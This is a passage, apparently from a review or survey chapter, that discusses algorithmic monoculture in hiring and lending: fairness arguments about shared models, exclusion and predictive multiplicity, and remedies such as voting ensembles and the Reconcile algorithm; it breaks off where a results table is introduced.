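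Peng and Garg also tested the theory on census data from Texas, counting people with high incomes as good applicants. They trained 45 models, each on a different pair of the ten available features, and kept the 20 most accurate. Five simulated firms with 1,000 jobs each then chose from 13,593 people. In 47 of 50 random sets of five similarly accurate models, firms hired more good applicants when each used a different model than when all of them shared any one of the five. In California this happened in only 19 of 50 sets, which Peng and Garg suggest may be because the errors there were not light-tailed. The design favours polyculture, because five models with two features each can draw on up to ten features, while a shared model has only two.

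Monoculture is riskiest for the most able applicants. If there are many firms and their errors are light-tailed, such an applicant would almost certainly find a job under polyculture, but under monoculture one bad estimate excludes her everywhere. Monoculture may therefore raise her chance of getting no job, even if it also raises her chance of getting her favourite one.

In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, applying widely helped less when firms shared a model. In Peng and Garg's model, it doesn't improve an applicant's chances at all under monoculture. It does under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, so polyculture favours people who can afford to apply widely. In American college admissions in 2021–22, applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

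### The number of jobs stays the same

Bommasani and colleagues warn that monoculture may shut some applicants out of the labour market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and firms fill every job, ten people will be jobless whichever algorithms the firms use.

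Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms. Firm 1 hires first. There are six ways to rank three people, and the example treats all of them as equally likely. Under monoculture, C is jobless when the shared ranking puts her last, which happens in 2 of 6 cases. Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 cases:

| Firm 1's first choice | Firm 1's possible rankings | C is jobless if Firm 2 prefers | Firm 2's possible rankings | Cases in which C is jobless |
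|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B to C | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | A to C | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | (C already has a job) | 6 | 0 |

C is jobless in 12 of 36 cases, again one in three. Under polyculture she can end up without a job even if neither firm ranks her last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, she is second on both lists but gets no job.

The two figures match because the rankings are random. When rankings contain information, the systems leave different people out. In the earlier example with candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, one candidate always goes without a job. It is the best candidate 12.9% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when both use recruiters.

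The argument also explains why studies of screening seem to show a much larger effect. In the earlier example of three employers that each reject 40% of applicants, if every acceptance led to a job, 93.6% of applicants would have work under polyculture and only 60% under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan point out that this comparison assumes polyculture creates more jobs. They accept that passing a screen can bring interview practice or confidence, but argue that passing is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

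Monoculture could still leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that polyculture can do this too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs and B misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again. Reversing a shared ranking would have changed who missed out. But that helps only if the shared ranking changes, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

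Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group, such as an ethnic minority. If every available algorithm ranked all the members of one group or another last, a shared algorithm could leave that entire group jobless, while a mixture of algorithms might not. But suppose no algorithm was that biased, and only as many applicants were rejected as the group has members. A shared algorithm then could not exclude the whole group, but a mixture still could. A mixture also gives little protection against a milder bias that all the algorithms share, such as the age bias that Bone and colleagues found in language models.

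One group can fare worse than another because firms' rankings agree more closely about its members. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that when colleges' rankings agree more about one group than another, members of the first group are more likely to end up without a place, even if every college ranks fairly. The proof covers only limited cases, such as a market with two colleges.

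The fixed-jobs argument is weaker outside hiring. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, arguing that lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. But a lender that finds too few good borrowers can invest the money elsewhere. In medicine the argument may not apply at all, because a wrong diagnosis for one patient does not lead to a correct diagnosis for another.

### When firms chase the same applicants

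When firms share an algorithm, some of their jobs may go unfilled. If ten firms can each interview one person and all choose the same top scorer, at most one of them will hire anybody. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) studied firms that see the same scores and choose whom to interview at the same time. Firms make fewer hires in total if they simply interview the highest scorers than if they take account of competition. As the number of interviews each firm can hold gets very small, the ratio of the larger total to the smaller approaches the number of firms.

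A firm that accounts for competition may interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants and skip the second tenth, where it expects more rivals. To do this well, it has to know how many other firms are interviewing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that even in a simple case, a firm would need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own records. They conclude that the hiring platform would have to publish the information.

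Their main model allows only one round of interviews. If firms instead keep interviewing until they reach a hiring target, pursuing the same applicants mainly leads to extra interviews, and the number of jobs can stay the same. The fixed-jobs argument is therefore more convincing for firms that can keep searching than for firms that stop after one failed round.

### How much firms can lose by choosing freely

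Peng and Garg's results compare a market where all firms must share one ranking with a market where none do. Real firms can often choose which ranking to use. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the two-firm model to any number of firms and rankings, some shared and some private (Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm paper). They proved that if no firm could do better by changing its ranking alone, the total value of the people hired is at least half what the best possible choice of rankings would achieve.

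The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. It divides the people whom firms would hire under the best choices into two sets:

1. Some are people whom, under the actual choices, other firms would hire before the firm's turn came. If they account for at least half of the best total, the actual total must also be at least half, because these people have jobs in both cases.
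2. The rest would still be available when the firm's turn came. If they account for more than half of the best total, consider what would happen if each firm switched, on its own, to the ranking it uses under the best choices. The gains available from these separate switches would add up to more than half of the best total. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

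The limit cannot be much lower in general. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another slightly less than 1, and a huge number of others nothing. Firms could share one of two rankings. The first always puts the best candidate at the top and orders everyone else at random. The second always places both valuable candidates high enough for some firm to hire them, but in random positions. Each firm prefers the first ranking because it wants the best candidate if it chooses first. If all firms use that ranking, they almost always hire only one valuable candidate, whereas they would hire both with the second.

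Hedden and Raghavan take the bound as evidence that monoculture does only modest harm when firms choose freely. A loss of up to half is not modest, though the smaller losses in the two-firm examples suggest that such extreme cases may be rare. The proof also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which excludes cases where sharing an algorithm turns a gain into a loss. The bound measures only what firms gain from their hires, not whether applicants get jobs they want.

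Biased rankings weaken the guarantee. The factor of two requires that a ranking is always at least as likely to put the better of two candidates first as second. If the right order may be only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, Kleinberg and colleagues prove a looser limit:

Best possible total / actual total ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

When δ = 0.5, the limit is 5. If the bias in rankings is unrestricted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

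### One ranking made from many

The two-firm model and the matching model both assume that firms' mistakes are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible. Recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with foreign accents. Algorithms often learn from overlapping data and process the same CVs. Firms gain less from using different rankings the more alike their errors are.

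Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared ranking can include everything the separate firms know. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

- *Ordinary monoculture:* all firms use one estimate of each candidate.
- *Polyculture:* each firm uses its own estimate.
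- *Pooled ranking:* all firms use the average of the estimates that the firms would have had under polyculture.

The pooled ranking led to the best hires, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture further back. The result was the same whether firms hired in turn or all made offers at once. Each decision under a pooled ranking uses every firm's estimate, rather than just one as under polyculture. Averaging 25 independent estimates, for example, reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1.

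Real estimates would bring a much smaller gain. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between language models' errors in rating CVs. At that correlation, averaging 25 estimates would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.41. Firms would also have to share their assessments of applicants with competitors, and somebody would have to pay to collect them. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling may not be practical, so their simulation is better evidence for the value of extra information than for the single-vendor systems that employers use now.

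### Workers whom nobody tries

A firm often finds out how good a worker is only by hiring her. If a shared algorithm underrates her, she may never get the chance to prove it wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They study it with a *multi-armed bandit*, a model in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards.

The first version of the model has two options, each with its own unknown chance of success. Everyone starts with the same few results from both. People then choose in turn, each picking the option with the better average among the results they can see. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results.

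If the better option happens to do badly early on, people stop choosing it, and its record never recovers. Suppose the starting results leave a 20% chance that a group gets stuck on the worse option for good. Under monoculture there is only one group, so the chance of failure is 20%. With three independent groups, the chance that all three get stuck is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If only some get stuck, an observer who combines the groups' records will have plenty of results for both options and can tell which is better.

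Hedden and Raghavan prove that monoculture fails more often than polyculture once people have made enough choices, and monoculture also did worse in simulations with 1,000 choices. However, failure here means that an observer who saw everyone's combined records could not identify the better option. Even when the observer could, groups stuck on the worse option will keep choosing it unless someone shows them those records.

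Hiring differs from this model because two firms can't hire the same person at once, so competition forces some of them to try people lower on the list. To test whether this removes polyculture's advantage, Hedden and Raghavan ran a second simulation, with 100 workers and 200 rounds of hiring. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the available worker they expected to perform best, and all firms then saw how every worker had performed. Firms still hired better workers over the 200 rounds under polyculture than under monoculture, and an observer with all the information made fewer mistakes about which workers were best. When the firms pooled their starting information, they hired much better workers than under polyculture, and the observer was about as accurate.

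The simulation gives all the systems an unrealistic advantage, because employers rarely learn how their competitors' staff perform. But it also leaves out deliberate experiments. Online platforms, for example, often show users options that the platforms don't expect to be the best, to learn more about those options. Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Danielle Li, Raymond and Bergman, who used hiring data from a Fortune 500 company to test an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was uncertain. It selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked people only by estimated quality.

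## Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects

Firms that share an algorithm may hire worse workers, but that loss falls mainly on the firms. An applicant who calls her rejection arbitrary usually means that the firm has wronged her. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary rejection by a single firm usually doesn't wrong the applicant, but that being rejected in the same way across a whole sector can.

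### Why one arbitrary refusal may wrong nobody

For Creel and Hellman, a decision is arbitrary if the procedure behind it serves the decider's own aims poorly. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces decides arbitrarily in this sense. Their argument that this wrongs nobody has four steps:

1. A lender with an arbitrary procedure makes less money than it could.
2. An applicant who objects to the arbitrariness is therefore telling the lender that it owes her a duty to do what is good for itself.
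3. The lender should take her interests into account, and they may sometimes outweigh its own. But this gives it no duty to pursue its own interests well.
4. So there is no general duty to avoid arbitrary procedures, and one arbitrary refusal wrongs nobody unless some other right is at stake.

The applicant might argue instead that the lender should treat like cases alike. Following the legal scholar Peter Westen, Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only for some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for the purpose of making widgets, but not for playing on a men's basketball team. If the widget factory hires only the woman, its rule has missed a good worker. This is again a loss to the factory, and it doesn't give the man a new complaint.

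Laws that require lenders to explain a refusal don't establish a right to a sensible rule either. Even when the rule is a poor one, an explanation can expose an illegal reason, show the applicant what to change, or let her correct a bankruptcy wrongly listed on her file. A rational rule can also wrong people. Refusing to hire someone because of race is wrong even when race happens to predict what the employer wants to know.

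A loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted can make a different complaint, that the lender could have accepted her at no cost to itself. Her rejection was not arbitrary by this definition, but her complaint doesn't depend on the odd duty in step 2, so the argument doesn't refute it. However, an applicant whom only the lender's current model accepts could make the same complaint if the lender switched models. Accuracy gives neither applicant a stronger claim to a loan, though both might have a claim to a chance of getting one.

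### Promises, public agencies and the only bank in town

Creel and Hellman make an exception when the decision-maker has some further duty. A criminal court has a duty to be accurate because so much is at stake for the defendant. An employer who promises to use certain criteria may wrong applicants by using others. So may an employer who lets people rely on its criteria, as when someone takes a degree because the job demands it. Creel and Hellman are unsure how far the duty based on reliance extends. They imagine an employer who interviews three people with all the advertised qualifications, then realizes that she misjudged what the job needs and hires someone quite different. They think she wrongs none of the three.

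Even a firm promise would do little for the loan applicant. If the lender had promised to judge her only on income and repayment history, it would keep that promise with either of two models that used nothing else, even though she would get the loan under only one of them. A lender can also avoid the duty by announcing nothing.

The argument is weaker for public agencies, because their aims are not their own and they are not free to pursue them badly. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that the law often requires a rational basis for government rules, since people the government turns down have nowhere else to go. They describe software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. An assessor entered "none" in the field for foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated.

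Creel and Hellman could say that the wrong is a failure to serve the public or apply the policy correctly, and that arbitrariness is only a sign of that failure. Either way, the patient has a complaint against the agency that a customer would not have against a private firm. Step 4 therefore does little to excuse courts, prisons or welfare offices.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the applicant can apply elsewhere. If her town has one bank and she can't borrow from any other, one refusal shuts her out of credit as completely as 20 refusals from lenders that share a model. In that case, the number of lenders that refused her matters less than what options she has left.

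### Whether important decisions call for good reasons

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that when the stakes are high, respect for the people affected requires even private firms to justify how they decide. They accept that companies are often legally free to decide badly, and that in theory competitors with better methods should drive out those that do. But people would not tolerate a lender that flipped a coin or went by the colour of applicants' sneakers. They add that the chance to apply elsewhere may do little to weaken the requirement to justify the procedure.

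They also reject the comparison between a model and a manager with odd tastes. Organizations usually make hiring, lending and admissions decisions through formal procedures, partly to restrain individual whims. A model that takes over such a procedure should therefore meet the standards people expect of the organization.

The duty they describe differs from the one in step 2 and is closer to a duty not to disappoint someone seriously when nobody benefits. Creel and Hellman could reply that a lender doesn't owe anyone a loan, so refusing takes nothing from the applicant. They could also attribute the reaction to the sneaker rule to suspicion, since a senseless rule may hide a bad motive. American courts test whether some government rules are rational partly to "smoke out" such motives. People also often consider lotteries fair, so a random refusal does not always show disrespect.

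These replies don't cover an employer who could easily find out who is qualified and doesn't bother. Applicants who spent days on their applications could resent this even if they were certain the employer had no bad motive. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan seem right that such applicants have a complaint, but it is about carelessness and is much weaker than a complaint about discrimination.

A careful lender can also meet the duty to give reasons more easily than it may seem, because it can point to the accuracy of any model in the Rashomon set, including the one that rejected the loan applicant.

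The duty is stronger where every available model is weak. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that deployed models typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a standard measure of how well they rank cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They ask how accurate a model must be before an agency may use it to help decide whether to take children from their parents, but give no figure. Noisy outcomes lower accuracy and tend to enlarge the Rashomon set, so accuracy may be a poor justification in the areas where many rival models exist.

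Multiplicity can also create a duty to choose one rule over another. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the view that if only one of two equally accurate rules lets people improve their result, the decision-maker ought to use that one. On this view, a lender that has an equally accurate model without country of birth could not defend using an applicant's country of birth by saying that accuracy required it.

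### When every lender refuses

Suppose the few graduates of a small college in a lender's data all happened to default. A model trained on that data may learn to reject everyone who went there. If only one lender uses the model, a graduate can borrow elsewhere, but if every lender trains on the same data, she may not be able to borrow at all. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, whether or not the excluded belong to a protected group.

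They don't defend this premise at length, but point out that quite different moral theories would support it. For example, the exclusion may leave a person without real freedom to shape her life, or keep her at the bottom of a social hierarchy. The need for justification grows with the share of opportunities closed to her and with how much they matter.

An arbitrary rule has no justification, because it doesn't even help the firms that use it. A rational rule does help them, but that benefit may not justify severe exclusion. Creel and Hellman conclude that remedies should aim to break up repeated exclusion rather than remove every arbitrary rule.

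Their own definition makes arbitrary rules harder to find than this suggests, because they judge a procedure by the evidence available to the decider. A model that did well on cases held back from training gave the lenders good evidence, even if what it learned about the college was a fluke, so the lenders did not act arbitrarily in using it.

Multiplicity offers a better argument. Each lender can justify using an accurate model, but accuracy can't justify having every lender use the same model when others are just as accurate. Creel and Hellman make a similar point about credit scores. They cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who reported that 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. If one bureau's scores came to dominate the market, consumers it scored unusually low would lose the benefit of their higher scores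 at the other two, and nobody could give a good reason for choosing that bureau.

Creel and Hellman accept that a model is not unfair to someone for getting that person wrong once, so this standard does not condemn every imperfect model. They object to repeating the mistake, even about a single person, whom they call an "algorithmic Job" after the biblical figure.

It is unclear who wrongs this person. If each lender is entitled to refuse her, no single lender has wronged her. Creel and Hellman want the state to stop any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector, which suggests that her complaint is against how the market works and those with the power to change it.

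### Bottlenecks

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) examine the structure of the market in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. They build on the work of the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a decision point that controls access to later opportunities a *bottleneck*. To show why a fair test is not enough, they adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors have all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. If every child trains in the same academies from birth, the contest is fair, but a child with a gift for writing still has no path to a good life.

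Fishkin rates a bottleneck by its *severity* and its *legitimacy*. Severity combines how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects with how strictly it controls them. Legitimacy is how well the bottleneck's purpose and accuracy justify it. Jain and colleagues argue that severity alone can justify intervening, even when the bottleneck is legitimate.

They value different algorithms only for their effect on each person's pattern of outcomes over time. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and a free choice of work, and leaves out a different 1% each year. This society has one decider and one criterion, but nobody is shut out for long. If 20 quite different algorithms all reject the same people, however, the variety does not help those people. Counting vendors is therefore not enough to establish how each person fares over time.

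By this standard, the pymetrics models were a much milder bottleneck than the warriors' contest. They recommended more than half of applications, and everyone the researchers tested against the full range of models got a recommendation from some of them.

The imaginary society is rich, so it avoids the hard problem of scarce good jobs. Changing the algorithm does not create more of them, and Jain and colleagues accept that algorithms rarely determine which roles a society has. Putting severity first also counts against some tests that most people want to be strict, such as a licensing exam for surgeons. A defender could say that such an exam only deserves closer scrutiny, which it may pass, but then the exam's legitimacy decides the matter rather than its severity.

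### What the excluded could reasonably reject

Creel (2025), in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, asks whether it is unfair to let an algorithm's quirks keep excluding a few people, and whether the answer depends on bias. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan summarize, she draws on *contractualism*, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, which condemns arrangements that someone could reasonably reject. She argues that people excluded under monoculture could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than merely shift it to others. She favours having each firm add some randomness to its screening. Her argument applies even if the excluded people have nothing in common except that the algorithm misjudged them.

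In an example from Creel and Hellman, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate one finds all except Alice. Suppose nine firms are hiring. If they all use the first model, all nine miss Juan. If each firm instead picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all nine miss him is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%. Alice is then left off four or five shortlists on average, but Juan would be left off all nine if every firm used the first model, so he has the stronger complaint. The firms' screening is equally accurate either way.

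The example looks different if each firm has only one job, because one of the ten qualified people must then end up without a job, whichever models the firms use. Randomizing only moves the joblessness from Juan to someone else, which is not enough under Creel's own condition. Her argument therefore depends on counting a place on the shortlist as valuable in itself or as a real chance of a job. She treats it as a chance, and holds that applicants have one only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them.

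### Whether a shortlist matters without a job

Hedden and Raghavan think this is the wrong thing to count. An applicant whom an algorithm screens out still had a chance while she was preparing her application, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the championship when the season began. They look instead at who ends up with a job, and because the number of jobs is roughly fixed, they deny that monoculture excludes more people.

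The comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is. A team usually misses the playoffs because it lost matches, whereas Juan missed every shortlist because the model was wrong about him. A place on the shortlist may also affect who gets the job, in which case Hedden and Raghavan agree that the place matters. If recruiters rarely look at applicants without a recommendation, as Bommasani and colleagues assume, they have little chance to notice the model's mistakes.

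An employer could test how much this matters by sending its recruiters a random sample of the applications its model screened out, without marking them as rejected, and counting how many of those applicants it hired. If it hired many of them, wider screening would change who gets work. If it hired almost none, Hedden and Raghavan's position would be much stronger.

Their reply is also weaker where one person's loss is not another's gain. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every ceremony can honour the same actor. Social media bans are a more serious case. If all platforms used the same moderation model, a user it wrongly flagged could lose her account on every platform, and nobody would gain an account as a result.

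### Whether groups are more at risk

Excluding a whole ethnic group would be worse than excluding scattered individuals, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect this to happen more often under monoculture. Suppose 100 candidates belong to ten groups of ten, there are 90 jobs, and nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. The chance that the ten people left out are all the members of a particular group is about 1 in 17 trillion under both monoculture and polyculture. They add that discrimination may be easier to find under monoculture because one ranking determines the outcome, while under polyculture the outcome depends on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire.

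But real rankings are not random, and a group can suffer badly long before all its members are jobless. Bommasani and colleagues found racial gaps at individual positions, which shows that a vendor's models can disadvantage groups, but not that a mixture of vendors would have done better. A single ranking is also hard to check if the vendor keeps it secret.

Evidence about how biased the available algorithms are and how much their biases overlap would settle the matter. Creel's argument doesn't depend on this evidence because it makes no claim about groups.

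### Unequal merit and the case for a lottery

The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it. This seems to favour polyculture, because a fixed shared ranking gives each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, while a mixture of algorithms might give most people a chance in between. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that a mixture of fixed algorithms determines every outcome once the hiring order is settled.

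Hedden and Raghavan also deny that job applicants have equal claims, since some are better qualified. Broome would still hold a lottery, weighted by the strength of each claim, because he finds it implausible that someone whose claim falls just short should have no chance. They think fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

Even if Broome is right, they argue, monoculture might come closer to his ideal. Suppose fairness requires a 90% chance for one candidate and 10% for another. Giving the first candidate the job outright puts each candidate's chance 10 percentage points from the ideal, while a coin toss puts it 40 points away.

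But this assumes that the ranking puts the right person first. If it puts the other candidate first, it misses by 90 points. If it is right with probability p, the average miss in percentage points is:

10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 80p

This is less than 40 only if the ranking is right more than 62.5% of the time. When good models split evenly on whether an applicant is qualified, half of them are wrong about her, so a model picked from them does no better on her case than a coin toss. One applicant may have a stronger claim than another, but the firm cannot tell, so Broome's rule for equal claims seems a reasonable guide.

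Hedden and Raghavan have the better argument when nearly all good models agree about a person. How often they agree varies with the task, since models disagreed far more about people in the COMPAS data than about people in the older census data.

### Whether the same people lose every year

Even if monoculture leaves no more people jobless than polyculture in a given year, it might leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that polyculture can do this too, and that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking will change.

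They also argue that if polyculture is more accurate because a mixture of algorithms draws on more information, its choices should vary less from year to year, which could make employment more unequal over time.

Such inequality would at least have a reason behind it, unlike a repeated mistake. Vendors do not always update their information about people promptly, as pymetrics's reuse of old game results shows. A good retest, however, could improve someone's chances everywhere at once. To find out which system leaves more people persistently out of work, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, in markets with one vendor and in markets with several.

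### Effort and gaming

Under a strict monoculture, firms might pass an applicant's score to one another, so she could not learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a well-designed shared algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as their education. The stored game results show that a real system can come close to a strict monoculture, at least for some months.

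The opposite worry is that a single algorithm makes it too easy to *game* the system by raising one's score without becoming better at the job. A trick that works on one test is more useful if every firm uses that test, whereas real improvement tends to raise scores on all tests. But gaming can also be worthwhile under polyculture, if a trick greatly improves someone's chances at one firm. A shared algorithm that averaged many tests would make tricks less rewarding.

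Hedden and Raghavan also consider American college admissions. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half only the ACT, a rival standardized test. Most students prepare for one test and apply to half the colleges, while those with more time or money prepare for both. If every college then accepts either test, most students can apply anywhere, but those who prepared for both lose their advantage. So when polyculture rewards extra effort, it can partly be rewarding students for having more time or money.

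A shared algorithm may even be better for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. In Jabbari's tests on German credit data, far more rejected applicants could gain approval from a single model with a limited change to their records than could gain it from all 24 models at once. Under monoculture, one improvement might therefore get an applicant accepted everywhere, provided that someone tells her what it is and she can make it. A 50-year-old whom the shared model scores lower because of her age cannot make that change.

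## Ways to reduce arbitrariness and repeated rejection

A rejected applicant can do little about an arbitrary or shared model, so most remedies change how lenders and employers build and use their models. Some make a decision depend less on which model the developer happened to train, and others make it less likely that every lender or employer rejects the same person, but a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

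### Letting many models vote

A lender can train many models and follow the majority instead of deploying one good model. It might train 101 models, each on a different random resample of its records, and accept an applicant if at least 51 of them do. It could also average the models' scores and compare the average with the acceptance threshold.

Voting works well when a large majority of models agree. If 80% of the models the lender could train would accept an applicant, two models picked at random give her the same answer 68% of the time, while two separate votes of 101 models almost always do. But if only 52% would accept her, two votes agree only about 55% of the time. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that voting alone cannot overcome arbitrariness.

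In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks on seven datasets and found that predictions made by a vote of five to 20 networks were about as accurate as those of single networks. Combining networks also made explanations more stable. On German credit data, pairs of single networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features, so the reasons in a rejection notice could depend on the random seed. The main drawback of voting is that the lender has to train and run many models.

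### Referring close cases to a person

A lender can also use the vote to find cases that are too close to call and pass them to a person. Black, Leino and Fredrikson let an ensemble answer only when a majority at least that large would occur no more than 5% of the time if models were evenly divided. With ten networks, a 9–1 split is enough but 8–2 is not. Ensembles of five abstained on every case, because even a 5–0 split would occur 6.25% of the time.

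No two ensembles of ten or more networks gave anyone opposite answers, whereas single networks gave conflicting predictions to 57% of people in the German credit data. But ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and 3–6% of cases in the other datasets. With 20 networks, these figures fell to 16.5% and 1–4%. Some arbitrariness remains, because one ensemble may reject an applicant whom another would have referred to a loan officer.

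Cooper and colleagues set a minimum self-consistency instead. Their threshold of 0.75 means that about 85% of the models must agree. On the older census income data, single random forests misclassified 17% of people. The ensemble misclassified 8% of the people it decided on. The error rate among those it abstained on was close to 40%.

On COMPAS, however, almost half of the cases would fall below the threshold. To reduce referrals, Cooper and colleagues tried a version in which each of the 101 voters was itself a vote of many models. It abstained less often, but its error rate on the census cases it decided was 14%. On mortgage data from New York, single models wrongly predicted "no" 0.7 percentage points more often for Hispanic applicants than for others. The new version lowered this error rate for both groups but widened the gap to 2.2 points.

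Abstaining makes the model's record look better, but it helps the people referred only if the reviewer decides better than the model would have. This is plausible if the reviewer can interview the applicant or ask for more documents, but a reviewer who sees only the same file lacks the same information the model did.

### Correcting the model that the data refute

Voting settles a disagreement without finding out which models are wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement itself to find mistakes. Their Reconcile algorithm needs two models that predict probabilities and a set of people whose outcomes are known:

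1. Find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than ε. If these people make up less than a share α of the total, stop.
2. Divide them into those for whom model A's prediction is higher and those for whom model B's is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the actual rate of the outcome. Pick the model and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups.
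4. Shift that model's predictions for that group by the size of the error, then return to step 1.

Suppose model A predicts a 60% risk of default for 100 out of 1,000 borrowers, and model B predicts 30% for the same 100. If 35 of them defaulted, model A has the larger error, so the algorithm lowers model A's predictions for this group by 25 points, to 35%. The two models' predictions then differ by five points.

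Reconcile must stop because every correction lowers a model's *Brier score*, which cannot fall below zero, the score of a perfect model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the outcomes (1 or 0). Correcting an error of size Δ in a group that makes up a share μ of people lowers the score by μΔ², which in the example is 0.1 × 0.25², or 0.00625.

The corrections also cannot become too small to matter. As long as the models disagree about at least a share α of people, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of everyone. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than ε, so the actual rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. The best available correction therefore lowers a Brier score by at least:

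(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. This is compatible with the Rashomon effect because the improved model may fall outside the class the developer started with. For example, a simple scorecard may become a scorecard with a list of exceptions. A lender that must keep its model simple will still have competing models to choose from.

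The procedure guarantees broad agreement, but not that the predictions are correct. If 35% of a group default, the data cannot show whether everyone had a 35% risk, or whether 35% were certain to default and the rest certain to repay. Predictions for some people will also still conflict. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours the person, which is practical if there are few such cases.

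In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the Reconcile algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of models, using five datasets that included COMPAS and German credit. The models in each pair had similar Brier scores, but their predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points for at least 5% of people. Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was at least 344. Afterwards, differences that large had almost always disappeared, and the models were generally more accurate.

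However, a tolerance of 20 points is wide. If one model estimated an applicant's risk at 42% and the other at 58%, a threshold of 50% would mean she got a loan under only one of them. Behzad and colleagues mention an extension by Du and colleagues (2024) that is also aimed at making the models agree on the resulting decision.

To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two, kept one of them, reconciled it with a third, and so on. On average, the final model's Brier score was 0.032 better than a majority vote's but 0.130 worse than a plain average of the models' predictions. Reconcile had an advantage in these comparisons because it used outcomes from extra data that the other methods did not use. The order of the models is one more arbitrary choice, and it affected the results. On the census data, one order gave a score of 0.155 and another gave 0.146.

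Reconcile's clearest advantage was its resistance to bad models. When Behzad and colleagues replaced some of the models with random predictors, two or three replacements badly damaged a vote, while Reconcile did better than the vote until every model was random. They also prove that if one model is accurate about a minority group, reconciling it with a worse model limits the worse model's error on that group. But with the tolerances from their experiments, the proof covers only groups that make up at least 97% of the population.

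### Editing a whole Rashomon set

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start with the 25 best models from a larger pool and edit their predictions in three ways:

- *Outlier correction* looks for people whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction. It changes the record to fit the prediction, and the developer may then retrain the models.
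- *Local patching* looks at the people most similar to a new applicant. If a model's errors about them mostly go in one direction, the method shifts its prediction for the applicant the other way.
- *Pairwise reconciliation* repeatedly picks the models that disagree most. Where they disagree, it shifts the less accurate one towards a mix of the actual outcomes and the average prediction of all 25 models. It keeps the change only if the Brier score improves.

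The table shows percentage changes relative to simply averaging the models. Two models count as disagreeing about a person if their scores differ by more than five points.

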